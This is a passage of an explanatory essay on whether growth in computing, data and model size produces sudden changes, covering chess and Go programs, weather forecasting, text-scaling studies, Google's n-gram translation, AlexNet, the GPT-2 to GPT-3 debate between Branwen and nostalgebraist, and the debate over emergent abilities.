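Wentworth describes a producer choosing the best mix of technologies at current prices. A small price change usually doesn't alter the best choice, but once prices have moved far enough, a different technology suddenly becomes the best. A smooth fall in the price of computing could therefore cause a series of abrupt changes, each at the price where another idea becomes profitable. Wentworth mentions Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, as having made all sorts of ideas profitable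 in this way.

Commenters disputed several of the examples. One argued that Gutenberg's real contribution was a cheap way to cast durable letters in lead, without which printing was no cheaper than copying by hand. Another said that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century mechanical computers lacked both customers and sufficiently precise gears. The most general objection was that prices usually change because of another invention, so insight is still the ultimate limit.

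This last objection is sound, and cheaper chips took a great deal of ingenuity. But the distinction still helps predict who needs the next insight. If chip makers have a known way to keep lowering prices, a company designing a pocket computer can wait for the price it needs, but it can't count on a discovery that nobody is on course to make.

### Chess gained about the same from each tenfold increase

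Chess is useful for studying the effects of repeated scale-ups because programs have used very different amounts of computing for the same task. A chess program tries out possible moves and replies, then estimates how good each resulting position is. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a simple example in which each player always has ten possible moves. Each extra move of depth then multiplies the work by ten, so looking four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, takes 10⁴ = 10,000 evaluations, and looking six ahead takes a million.

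Players' strength is measured in Elo points. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Thompson and colleagues compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the computing the programs used grew about a hundred million times. Each tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Under the Elo formula, a program that gained 242 points would score about 80 per cent against its earlier version. After another tenfold increase, it would again score about 80 per cent against the version just before it. Each gain was the same size but took ten times as much additional computing as the previous one.

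Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the variation in strength to computing power, leaving 12 per cent for better programs and everything else. This probably overstates the effect of computing power. Programs improved over the same decades in which machines became faster, so a straight line fitted to strength and computing power includes some of the effect of better programs. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, with far less computing power than IBM used to beat him.

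Estimates of how much a given chess program gains from extra speed have fallen over time. In *Computer Chess Strength*, a discussion on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, jack512 writes that Ken Thompson estimated in 1982 that doubling computing power was worth about 100 rating points. IBM's engineers planned on 200 points for a tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling. According to *The New Chess World Champion*, an essay on computer chess, the estimate fell from 50 points to about 30 in ten years.

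Search depth helps to explain the fall. Searching four moves ahead instead of two reveals many simple traps, but a program that already searches twenty moves ahead seldom chooses a different move after searching one more. Guid and Bratko tested three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmasters' games and confirmed that extra search had diminishing returns. How quickly the returns diminished depended on the position and on how well the program evaluated positions. Later programs also skip unpromising lines, so an extra move of depth takes less time but adds less strength. The long-run gain of 73 points per doubling could persist despite these diminishing returns because people kept improving the programs.

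In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Its 480 specialised chess processors let it examine 200 million positions a second. The match showed that a machine could reach the highest human level mainly by searching very fast, in a game that many people thought required intuition. Chess programs had reached that level through steady improvement, having earlier passed club players and then masters. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in their ratings between 1984 and 2018.

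The match also did not show that the same method would work elsewhere. Deep Blue's specialised processors could only play chess. Go has so many more possible moves at each turn that searching ahead becomes impractical after far fewer moves. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go.

Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power added 246 rating points in Go, almost the same gain as in chess, but computing power accounted for only 49 per cent of the variation in Go programs' strength. Programs improved markedly in 2006 with a new search method that plays out many random games. AlphaGo added neural networks that had learned to judge positions and suggest moves. It beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, less than twenty years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.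 Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo also used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, so neither the new methods nor the extra computing power alone explains its win.

Chess programs have continued to improve since 1997. In 2021 the best one was rated 3,547, which was 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached. By the Elo formula, that human would score about 2 per cent of the points against it. Players now use such programs to check their analysis and prepare openings, a real change from using them as opponents. But this change took cheap personal computers and good software as well as stronger play, and the programs still do nothing except chess.

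### Weather forecasts gained about a day per decade

Weather forecasters use computers more practically, and over an even larger range of scales. A traditional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Smaller boxes give more detail, but halving their length, width and height produces eight times as many. The European forecasting centre reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. According to Thompson and colleagues, reaching a common goal of 1-kilometre boxes with more detailed physics would take 2,000 times as much computing.

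At the US weather agency NOAA, computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of temperature forecasts three days ahead fell by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase. The error was 5.8 degrees in 1972 and 3.0 in 2017.

Forecasters also measure progress by how far ahead they can predict with a given accuracy. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* describes a gain of about one day per decade over forty years. Simmons and Hollingsworth, in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, had earlier reported about the same gain over a single decade in the northern hemisphere. At that rate, a six-day forecast should be as accurate in ten years as a five-day forecast is today. WMO credits advances in weather science and computing, and forecasters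 also had much better observations, especially from satellites.

We would expect steady gains like these in a chaotic system, where small errors grow. If any error in the starting conditions doubled every two days, halving the initial error would delay the same final error by two days, and halving it again would add only two more. An enormous improvement in the estimate of the starting conditions and in the calculations therefore extends the forecast only modestly.

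Extending the range of reliable forecasts can still make something new possible. If evacuating a stretch of coast takes three days, a forecast that is reliable only two days ahead comes too late. But towns and industries need different amounts of warning, so they became able to make better plans at different times as forecasts improved, and forecasting as a whole did not transform in any single decade.

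Forecasts improved further with a different method, the learned model, which predicts the weather from patterns in decades of past weather instead of calculating it from the laws of physics. Google DeepMind built a learned model for hurricanes that has become one of the best tools available to forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center.

### A thousand times as much text

Language researchers came to the idea of scaling later. Around 2000, they mostly compared learning methods on the same small collections of text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) wanted to improve a grammar checker and first tried the easier approach of giving existing methods much more text.

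Banko and Brill studied the task of choosing between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so a program can hide the word, guess it and check the guess against the original. They assembled a billion words of text, a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this problem, and trained several simple methods on increasing amounts of it. They tested the methods on a million words of Wall Street Journal text that was not in the training data.

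Banko and Brill first trained one method on up to a million words and plotted the results on an ordinary scale, where the curve seemed to be flattening out. When they used up to a billion words and counted in factors of ten, they could see that accuracy was still rising by a roughly equal amount with each tenfold increase in text. In choosing between "then" and "than", one method went from 96.2 per cent accuracy with a million words to 98.8 per cent with a billion, so its errors fell by about two thirds. For "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent.

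The amount of text mattered more than the choice of method. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, reports that the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. Small-scale experiments were also a poor guide to which method to scale up, because the ranking changed with the amount of text. A very simple method that looked only at the neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Combining several methods by a vote improved results when text was scarce but worsened them when it was plentiful.

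The same papers also describe limits to what more text can do. Banko and Brill examined the mistakes that one method still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57 per cent to words or contexts that the program had not seen, which more text might fix. Another 42 per cent involved sentences such as "It's like you're king of the hill", where the nearby words don't show whether "you're" or "your" is correct. A program that looks only at nearby words can't learn to resolve these cases, however much text it is trained on.

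Extra text helped much less when its labels were unreliable. In another test, Banko and Brill let programs trained on a million words label the rest of the collection themselves, keeping only the labels that ten versions agreed on. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2 per cent with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9 per cent with 500 million, slightly below its starting level. Even with correct labels, the programs had only become better at choosing between two words.

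### Google's two trillion words

Google soon went much further with translation. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes language models trained on up to two trillion tokens. These worked quite differently from GPT-3. A patent application from the same team, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, explains the method. To translate a French sentence *f*, the system looks for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

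*P*(*e*) × *P*(*f* | *e*)

The first factor is the probability of the English sentence on its own, and the second is the probability that the French sentence would be its translation. Estimating the second requires pairs of translated documents, which are scarce, but the first requires only English, so the team could train that part on a huge amount of text from the web.

The language model was essentially a table of counts. An *n-gram* is a sequence of *n* words, and the model estimates the probability of the next word from how often it has followed the words before it. For example, if "strong" appears 1,000 times and "strong tea" 20 times, the probability of "tea" after "strong" is 20 / 1,000, or 2 per cent. When the table doesn't contain a long sequence, the model looks up a shorter one and applies a fixed penalty. The team called this method Stupid Backoff, and found that it came close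 to the quality of a more sophisticated method as the amount of text increased. The largest table had up to 300 billion entries.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Google's Franz Och showed translation quality rising with every increase in training text. Many in the audience feared that their own work had become irrelevant. But the text had to double for each further improvement of the same size. Going from a billion words to two trillion takes 11 doublings, and another 11 would take about four quadrillion words. Saphra and colleagues write that once Google had reached the limit of what computers could handle, further gains meant spending twice as much on hardware or waiting for better machines. By 2013 an academic group with modest equipment had overtaken the large commercial systems at translating into English.

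The table itself made the method hard to improve. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five words, so even 300 billion entries cover almost none of them. Someone who has read about a red wheelbarrow can understand a green one, but the table stores the two phrases as separate entries. It also misses connections between words that are far apart. Researchers tried to add grammar and meaning to such systems, but Google's was still a table of phrases when the company replaced it.

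The replacement was neural translation, which uses networks of adjustable connections like those in GPT-3. These networks can learn that two words are similar and apply what they learn about one to the other. Within about two years, neural systems swept the field's annual competitions, and Google switched to them in 2016. Saphra and colleagues describe this as an abrupt end to a decade of steady growth.

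By Wentworth's distinction, neural translation was held back partly by the price of computing. Researchers had proposed its basic layout, in which one part of the network reads a sentence and another writes the translation, by 1997. It became practical once they could train large networks on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games that do many simple calculations at once. But it also needed new ideas, including a way for the network to give more weight to the relevant words of the original at each step. GPT-3 was later trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth as many as Google used to build its 2007 table, so the amount of text alone cannot explain what GPT-3 could do.

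### What was larger and what was new in AlexNet

Graphics processors had already changed another field, image recognition. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used them to train a neural network, now known as AlexNet, and entered it in an annual competition to identify the main object in a photograph. Each program could make five guesses per photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

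Its basic design, a convolutional network, was more than twenty years old. Such a network searches every part of an image for the same small patterns, then combines them into larger ones. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998, could read handwritten digits.

| | LeNet-5, 1998 | AlexNet, 2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000-fold |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 20-fold |
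| Size of each image | 28 × 28 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels, in colour | 64-fold in pixels |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 | 100-fold |

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also changed how the network learned. They used a simpler rule for each unit's output, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. In a test on a smaller network, this made training about six times as fast. They randomly switched off half the units in some layers during training so that the network would not just memorise the pictures, and they added altered copies of the images to the training data. They also wrote software that split the network between two graphics processors, which trained it in five or six days.

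AlexNet's size mattered, since removing any one of its middle layers made the results about two percentage points worse on a stricter test. But the winning entry also averaged the answers of seven networks, and a single network had an error rate of about 18 per cent. AlexNet applied an old principle at a new scale, with the help of several smaller inventions. It also required more than a million photographs that people had to label first.

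AI Impacts found that the competition's results did not jump by more than ten years' worth of progress, because they had already been improving quickly in the previous two years. The practical effect was still large. Within a year, Google was using a network of this kind to let people search their unlabelled photographs for things such as flowers or cars.

The error rate continued to fall, to under 4 per cent in 2015, and the networks became much deeper. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) tested the effect of adding layers alone by comparing ordinary networks of 18 and 34 layers. The deeper one made more mistakes, even on the pictures it had trained on. It did better only after the researchers added connections that let information skip some of the layers. This design change also let them train a network with 152 layers.

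### Why cheaper computers kept finding new uses

Only the classes of computer changed function repeatedly as one quantity grew, mainly because a computer can run any program. When computers became cheap enough to put in a laboratory, a home or a pocket, people used them for different work in each place, and other companies could supply the missing software, screens and networks. Chess programs, weather models and translation systems each did one job. More computing or text improved them in roughly equal steps, and larger changes generally came with a new method.

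The two patterns are connected, however. Neural networks for translation and images became practical because computing had become cheap, so growth in quantity helped bring about the change of method. Such growth could do this more than once, but a suitable idea would not necessarily be ready each time.

Developers train language models to improve a single score, as they did with chess programs, but people can use the same model for many purposes, as they can with a computer.

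## Did GPT-3 become something new by being larger?

The step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3 in 2020 is the best-documented large scale-up in AI that left the design nearly unchanged. Brown and colleagues published scores for all eight sizes of GPT-3, so we can see fairly well what size alone did.

### What OpenAI multiplied

GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and its training compute grew by roughly a hundred times. Brown and colleagues estimate compute as

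operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work again. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. A computer doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need ten years for this, compared with tens of days for GPT-2.

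GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in more than size. It could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, twice as many as GPT-2, and in alternate layers each token drew only on nearby text, which saved computation. An expanded version of GPT-2's text collection made up 22 per cent of GPT-3's training text, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and a filtered crawl of the web. OpenAI had tried to remove every language except English from GPT-2's text, but about 10 megabytes of French remained. In GPT-3's text, 7 per cent was in languages other than English, so its better translations can't be due to size alone.

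It is fairer to compare GPT-3 with its own smaller versions than with GPT-2, because all the versions of GPT-3 trained on the same text. One of them, with 1.3 billion parameters, was nearly the same size as GPT-2. It scored 4.4 per cent on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, without seeing any examples. GPT-2 had scored about 4 per cent, so the new text and design seem to have made little difference on this test. The full GPT-3 scored 14.6 per cent.

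### Learning a task from the prompt

Before GPT-3, people usually adapted a language model to a job by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on examples of that job, often thousands. Brown and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and put the examples in the *prompt*, the text a user gives the model to continue. A prompt might contain several English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence for the model to translate. They tested each model with an instruction and no examples, with one example, and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100.

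"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether a model could pick up an unfamiliar task from examples in its prompt. The model had to recover words with stray symbols inserted, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", which were unlikely to appear in its training text. The full GPT-3 recovered 8 per cent of the words with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with a hundred. The version with 13 billion parameters recovered 7 per cent with one example and 27 per cent with a hundred, so the larger model did better with one example than the smaller one did with a hundred.

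The table shows the percentage of answers that four of the eight versions of GPT-3 got right when the prompt included examples. Each version in the table is roughly ten times the size of the one before.

| Task | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
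| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from words | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Answering trivia questions | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Completing analogies (guessing gives 20) | 30.5 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Restoring reversed words | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Analogy scores rose by 10 to 13 points with each step up in model size, and trivia scores rose by 25, 25 and then 14. Addition improved much less evenly, with most of the gain on three-digit sums coming in the last step and more than half of the gain on two-digit sums in the step before. None of the models could restore words spelled backwards, possibly because they receive text in chunks of several letters.

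Different tasks became reliable at different model sizes, much as different properties appear in a random graph at different numbers of links. This is some evidence that steady growth in one quantity can cross several thresholds in turn. However, adding three-digit numbers is hardly different in kind from adding two-digit numbers. OpenAI also trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the scores can't show whether the rise between those sizes was sudden. Researchers still disagree about how common sudden gains are and whether they depend on how a test is scored.

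A fault in OpenAI's filter left some test questions in the training text, which could favour larger models because they can memorise more. Leaving out the affected questions changed most scores very little.

### Arithmetic and invented words

The arithmetic results let us separate the effect of size from the effect of a new method, which here was putting examples in the prompt. These are the scores for adding two-digit numbers:

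| | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.9 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| 175 billion parameters | 76.9 per cent | 100 per cent |

Most of the improvement came from size, which alone added 76 percentage points, while examples alone added less than four. The examples helped the large model more than the small one.

Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. They searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. But an experiment in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) suggests that it recalled some longer sums. The researchers asked for 12345678 + 87654321, and GPT-3 correctly answered with a row of nines. When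 they removed the last digit of the second number, it gave a row of nines again, although the correct answer is 21,111,110. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of such experiments, reports that larger models are much better at arithmetic, but that their accuracy closely follows how often the numbers appear in text. GPT-3 may well have calculated short sums and recalled a few famous long ones.

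Later models could add longer numbers but were still not fully reliable. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that most made errors on 20-digit numbers. The only model that stayed accurate on long numbers was a version of Gemini that could run code.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could use a word it had never seen. They wrote one example themselves, then defined five more invented words and asked GPT-3 for a sentence using each. They defined a "Burringo" as a car with very fast acceleration, and GPT-3 wrote about a father who drives one to work every day. To "screeg" something was to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 produced the past tense "screeghed". All five sentences were at least plausible. But the researchers tried this only on the largest model, so the test can't show that size made the difference.

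### The case that GPT-3 was something new

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in kind. In Branwen's account, GPT-2 had learned to do common language tasks such as summarising, while GPT-3 had learned to follow directions and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Branwen calls this ability *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn, and nobody had designed GPT-3 to have it.

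Branwen also suggests why size might produce it. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for the rules of addition, so memorising sums is the easier way to predict text at first. But no network can store every sum on the web. With enough text and parameters, learning the rules eventually takes less space than memorising the sums. The same could be true of working out a task from examples, and Branwen thinks GPT-2 was too small for this or had not trained on enough text. This conjecture would explain a threshold, but not the size at which it should occur.

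Branwen also estimated how many poems someone would have to read to find one worth showing to other people. The estimates were a few hundred for the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 for the largest, and about five for GPT-3. They appear in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who disagrees with Branwen about what the figures mean.

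Even a smooth rise in the share of good poems could have made GPT-3 useful where GPT-2 was not. Suppose reading a poem takes a minute and writing a good one takes half an hour. Finding a good poem would then take 50 to 100 minutes with GPT-2, longer than writing one, but only five minutes with GPT-3. These times depend on one reader's rough estimates of the share of good poems, though, and Branwen got GPT-3's ratio only after finding a prompt that worked well.

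Branwen concedes that the standard tests largely missed the change, and that no one would have expected such inventive writing from the scores. Brown and colleagues measured one aspect of the writing by showing people short news articles and asking whether a person or a machine had written each one. People judged correctly 62 per cent of the time for articles from the 1.3-billion-parameter version and 52 per cent of the time for articles from the full GPT-3, barely better than guessing.

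The gains from size were also unusually broad. A larger language model improved at trivia, analogies, translation and arithmetic, whereas faster machines had made chess programs better only at chess.

### The case that it was only a better GPT-2

In *GPT-3* (2020), a post subtitled "a disappointing paper", nostalgebraist argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 was arguably a fundamental advance because it showed what a much larger model could do before people knew. On this view, the power of size can surprise people only once, so showing it again with an even larger model was not a comparable discovery.

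In the 2021 essay, nostalgebraist went further and argued that most of the advance had already happened in the smallest of the new models. Even the GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a grasp of syntax and style that older networks lacked. Larger models mostly made the same strengths more reliable. Nostalgebraist ran a bot that wrote about 80,000 posts on the blogging site Tumblr, and moved it to a larger model three times, from 774 million parameters to 6.1 billion. Each move made an almost imperceptible difference. The bot seemed a little smarter by the end, but nostalgebraist could not name any new ability that came from its size.

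Nostalgebraist thinks that larger models write sensibly for longer before they fail, but fail just as badly. In one sample, GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film had Dumbledore die and later appear alive in hospital, then abruptly turned into a film review. Most of the news articles behind the 52 per cent result looked like ordinary news, but a few went completely wrong, so the result doesn't mean that every article was nearly perfect.

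The comparison with BERT supports nostalgebraist more directly. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-Large, a language model from Google. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, a fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 69.0 and GPT-3 scored 71.8, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 had only 32 examples of each task, whereas BERT-Large trained on 125,000 in total. Nostalgebraist replies that some of the tests provide only a few hundred training examples, and that BERT can do well with 10 to 100 examples if its user puts in enough effort.

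Nostalgebraist also thinks prompting is a poor way to measure what a model can do. An experimenter who wants to know whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end. Fine-tuning similarly rewards a model for the right answer, but a model given a prompt is only predicting how the text will continue, including any mistakes the text is likely to contain. GPT-3 may therefore have been far more capable than its scores suggest. If the scores were accurate, making a model 500 times larger than BERT had added remarkably little.

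The examples in a prompt may clarify the request without teaching the model the task. Nobody could learn French from the 64 pairs of sentences that Brown and colleagues put in their translation prompts. Janus, a pseudonymous writer, found that when GPT-3 failed to translate without examples, it had often repeated the French instead of attempting a translation. Once the request was clear, more examples did not help. In arithmetic, it is hard to see what the fiftieth example could add to the first 49. If a larger model is better at identifying the task from a prompt, its scores will rise even if it is no better at doing the task.

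Brown and colleagues left this question open. They thought that GPT-3 must have learned translation during training, but that it might be learning from the prompt how to unscramble words. The test with stray symbols gives some support to the idea about unscrambling, because accuracy kept rising after the first example. But the instruction only asked the model to unscramble the letters, so the early examples also showed it what kind of scrambling to expect.

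### What nostalgebraist later corrected

The 2020 post includes a correction by nostalgebraist, who had missed a graph on first reading that showed larger models gaining more from additional examples. This graph was more impressive than the one nostalgebraist had already criticised, but it did not change the conclusion.

In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist also withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting one imaginable on this kind of model. Nostalgebraist now thought this was wrong even as an exaggeration, because it was valuable to know what happens when a model is made so much larger, even if the answer is nothing especially new. Nostalgebraist still believed that large models are fundamentally like small ones, but admitted being too confident and wrongly presenting this view as a settled consensus.

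The most revealing correction was about usefulness. Nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would put examples in a prompt to get real work done, and that OpenAI did so only to illustrate the model's properties. Then OpenAI released a service that let people use GPT-3 in this way.

Nostalgebraist later added corrections to the 2021 essay. The essay had said that nobody knew how capable GPT-3 would be under a better test. One correction notes that a March 2021 paper presented a way to make GPT models perform about as well as BERT models of similar size, though nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3. The essay had also called arithmetic the only known case of an ability appearing suddenly. Another correction cites early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which performance on two more tasks rose sharply at around 100 billion parameters.

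In the comments on the 2020 post, one reader thought the two pieces made different arguments, the first about a paper and the second about the model. Nostalgebraist replied that both relied on the claim that the results from prompts were confusing and numerically unimpressive, and acknowledged that many commenters had rejected that claim. A reader of the 2021 essay pointed out that PaLM, a later Google model, seemed to have made jumps on about a quarter of the BIG-Bench tasks.

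### Abilities, usefulness and beliefs

Branwen and nostalgebraist disagree partly because they describe different things. GPT-3's abilities, its usefulness and researchers' beliefs about it did not all change in the same way.

As nostalgebraist says, most of GPT-3's abilities grew gradually with size, although three-digit addition is hard to describe as gradual. Some apparent thresholds also depend on how the model is tested. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with 100 million parameters identified every US president as George Washington, and that models needed about 3 billion parameters to get the order of presidents right. Nostalgebraist gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents to continue, and often found the right name among the ten most likely guesses, even with the smaller models.

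The change in usefulness was larger. A company using BERT needed a set of examples and a separately trained model for each job, while a user of GPT-3 could describe a new job in ordinary words or give a few examples. GPT-2 could be used this way too, but its results were usually too poor to be useful. Like aeroplanes before 1919, language models improved for some time before they were good enough for a new use. This is a good candidate for a change of function, even by the strict test of being different in kind and useful in practice. The smaller versions of GPT-3 show that size was the main cause.

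Beliefs changed most abruptly, but only after a delay. Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, recalls that the GPT-3 paper was met with no fanfare and much scoffing. Half a year later, it had won a best-paper award and researchers were saying they had predicted the results. By 2022, many thought it boringly obvious that larger models would be better. The account is partisan, but it suggests that nostalgebraist was wrong to think everybody had already learned the lesson from GPT-2. Branwen had also expected the gains to be slowing by about 100 billion parameters.

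People can be surprised again, though perhaps by something other than size. In a later note on the 2022 essay, Branwen describes the launch of ChatGPT as the next great shock and attributes the shock to a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page.

### A forecast about larger models

In 2021 nostalgebraist predicted that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate every routine language task that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, and people would make wonderful new things with them. But the models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not. Their abstract reasoning would sound more convincing but remain weak compared with their other abilities, and it would achieve little. By the time nostalgebraist published the draft that November, they no longer fully endorsed everything in it, though they did not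 single out this forecast.

A larger model would provide good evidence against the forecast if it was trained in much the same way as smaller ones and could do a kind of useful reasoning that they could not do even occasionally. If it had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the evidence would be weaker, because the forecast was about the effects of size. Even if the forecast is right, language models could change function again, since automating all routine language work would transform what people can do with them without giving the models a new kind of intelligence.

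## Do sudden gains recur as language models grow?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many cases similar to GPT-3's late improvement at three-digit addition. They came from GPT-3 and several other families of models, most of them built by Google and its sister company DeepMind. The paper called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. The rise could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

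Steady growth would keep producing new abilities if the thresholds for those abilities were spread over many model sizes. If the thresholds all lay at about the same size, the many new abilities would amount to a single transformation.

### Where the thresholds fell

The table gives the smallest training compute at which Wei and colleagues saw some of these abilities.

| Ability | Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Model |
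|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million | LaMDA |
| Recognising toxic comments | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion | Gopher |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion | GPT-3 |
| Mathematical word problems, with the steps written out | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion | LaMDA |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
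| Answering truthfully when a question invites a popular error | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion | Gopher |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion | PaLM |

The last entry took about 28,000 times as much compute as the first, but 15 of the 22 entries with a definite scale in the full list fall between 1.3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ operations, less than a fourfold range.

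This bunching partly reflects which models existed. Ten of those 15 abilities appeared only in the largest model of their family, so they could not have first appeared at a larger scale. They might have appeared at a smaller scale if developers had trained more sizes, since the second-largest GPT-3 used only about a thirteenth as much compute as the largest.

The size at which a sudden gain appears also depends on how the model is trained. Wei and colleagues report that training models to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and improved only those with around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models with a different design.

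The test of word meanings is the best evidence for recurrence in the list. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google instead trained PaLM, which also reads in one direction. The version with 62 billion parameters, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, failed too, but the version with 540 billion did clearly better than chance. This gain therefore did not require a new idea. It was modest, however, because the far smaller BERT-Large could already do the task after fine-tuning.

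The abilities on the list may also not all be separate. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey, describes experiments by Lu and colleagues with four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that relied on memory and one on grammar. If most of the other abilities depend on learning from the prompt, many of the jumps could be effects of gaining that one ability, which GPT-3 already had. Berti and colleagues question whether this finding still applies, since later models are much better.

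### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford argued that the jumps came from the way people marked the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the smooth fall in loss. If a model's chance of getting each token right is *p*, and an answer has *L* tokens that must all be right, then

accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

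This assumes that mistakes are independent of one another. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones. For an answer of ten digits, with each digit as one token, it gives:

| Chance that each digit is right | Whole answer right | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 per cent | 4 |
| 0.8 | 11 per cent | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60 per cent | 0.5 |

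A model's progress looks steady if we count wrong digits, but if we count only perfect answers, we see almost nothing, then a little, then a leap. A short test makes the leap look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model that gets 0.6 per cent of answers right on average has a 55 per cent chance of scoring zero, so it may seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked each whole answer right or wrong, performance seemed to jump with the largest model. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed changing to correct them, performance improved much more smoothly. With more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

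They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench tasks depended on one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives a point only for an exact match. The other gives a point only if the model gives the right option the highest probability, so a tiny change in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Finally, they created jumps on purpose by changing how they scored small networks trained to reproduce photographs. The networks improved smoothly with size, but they seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when a photograph counted as reproduced only if the error fell below a suitable cutoff.

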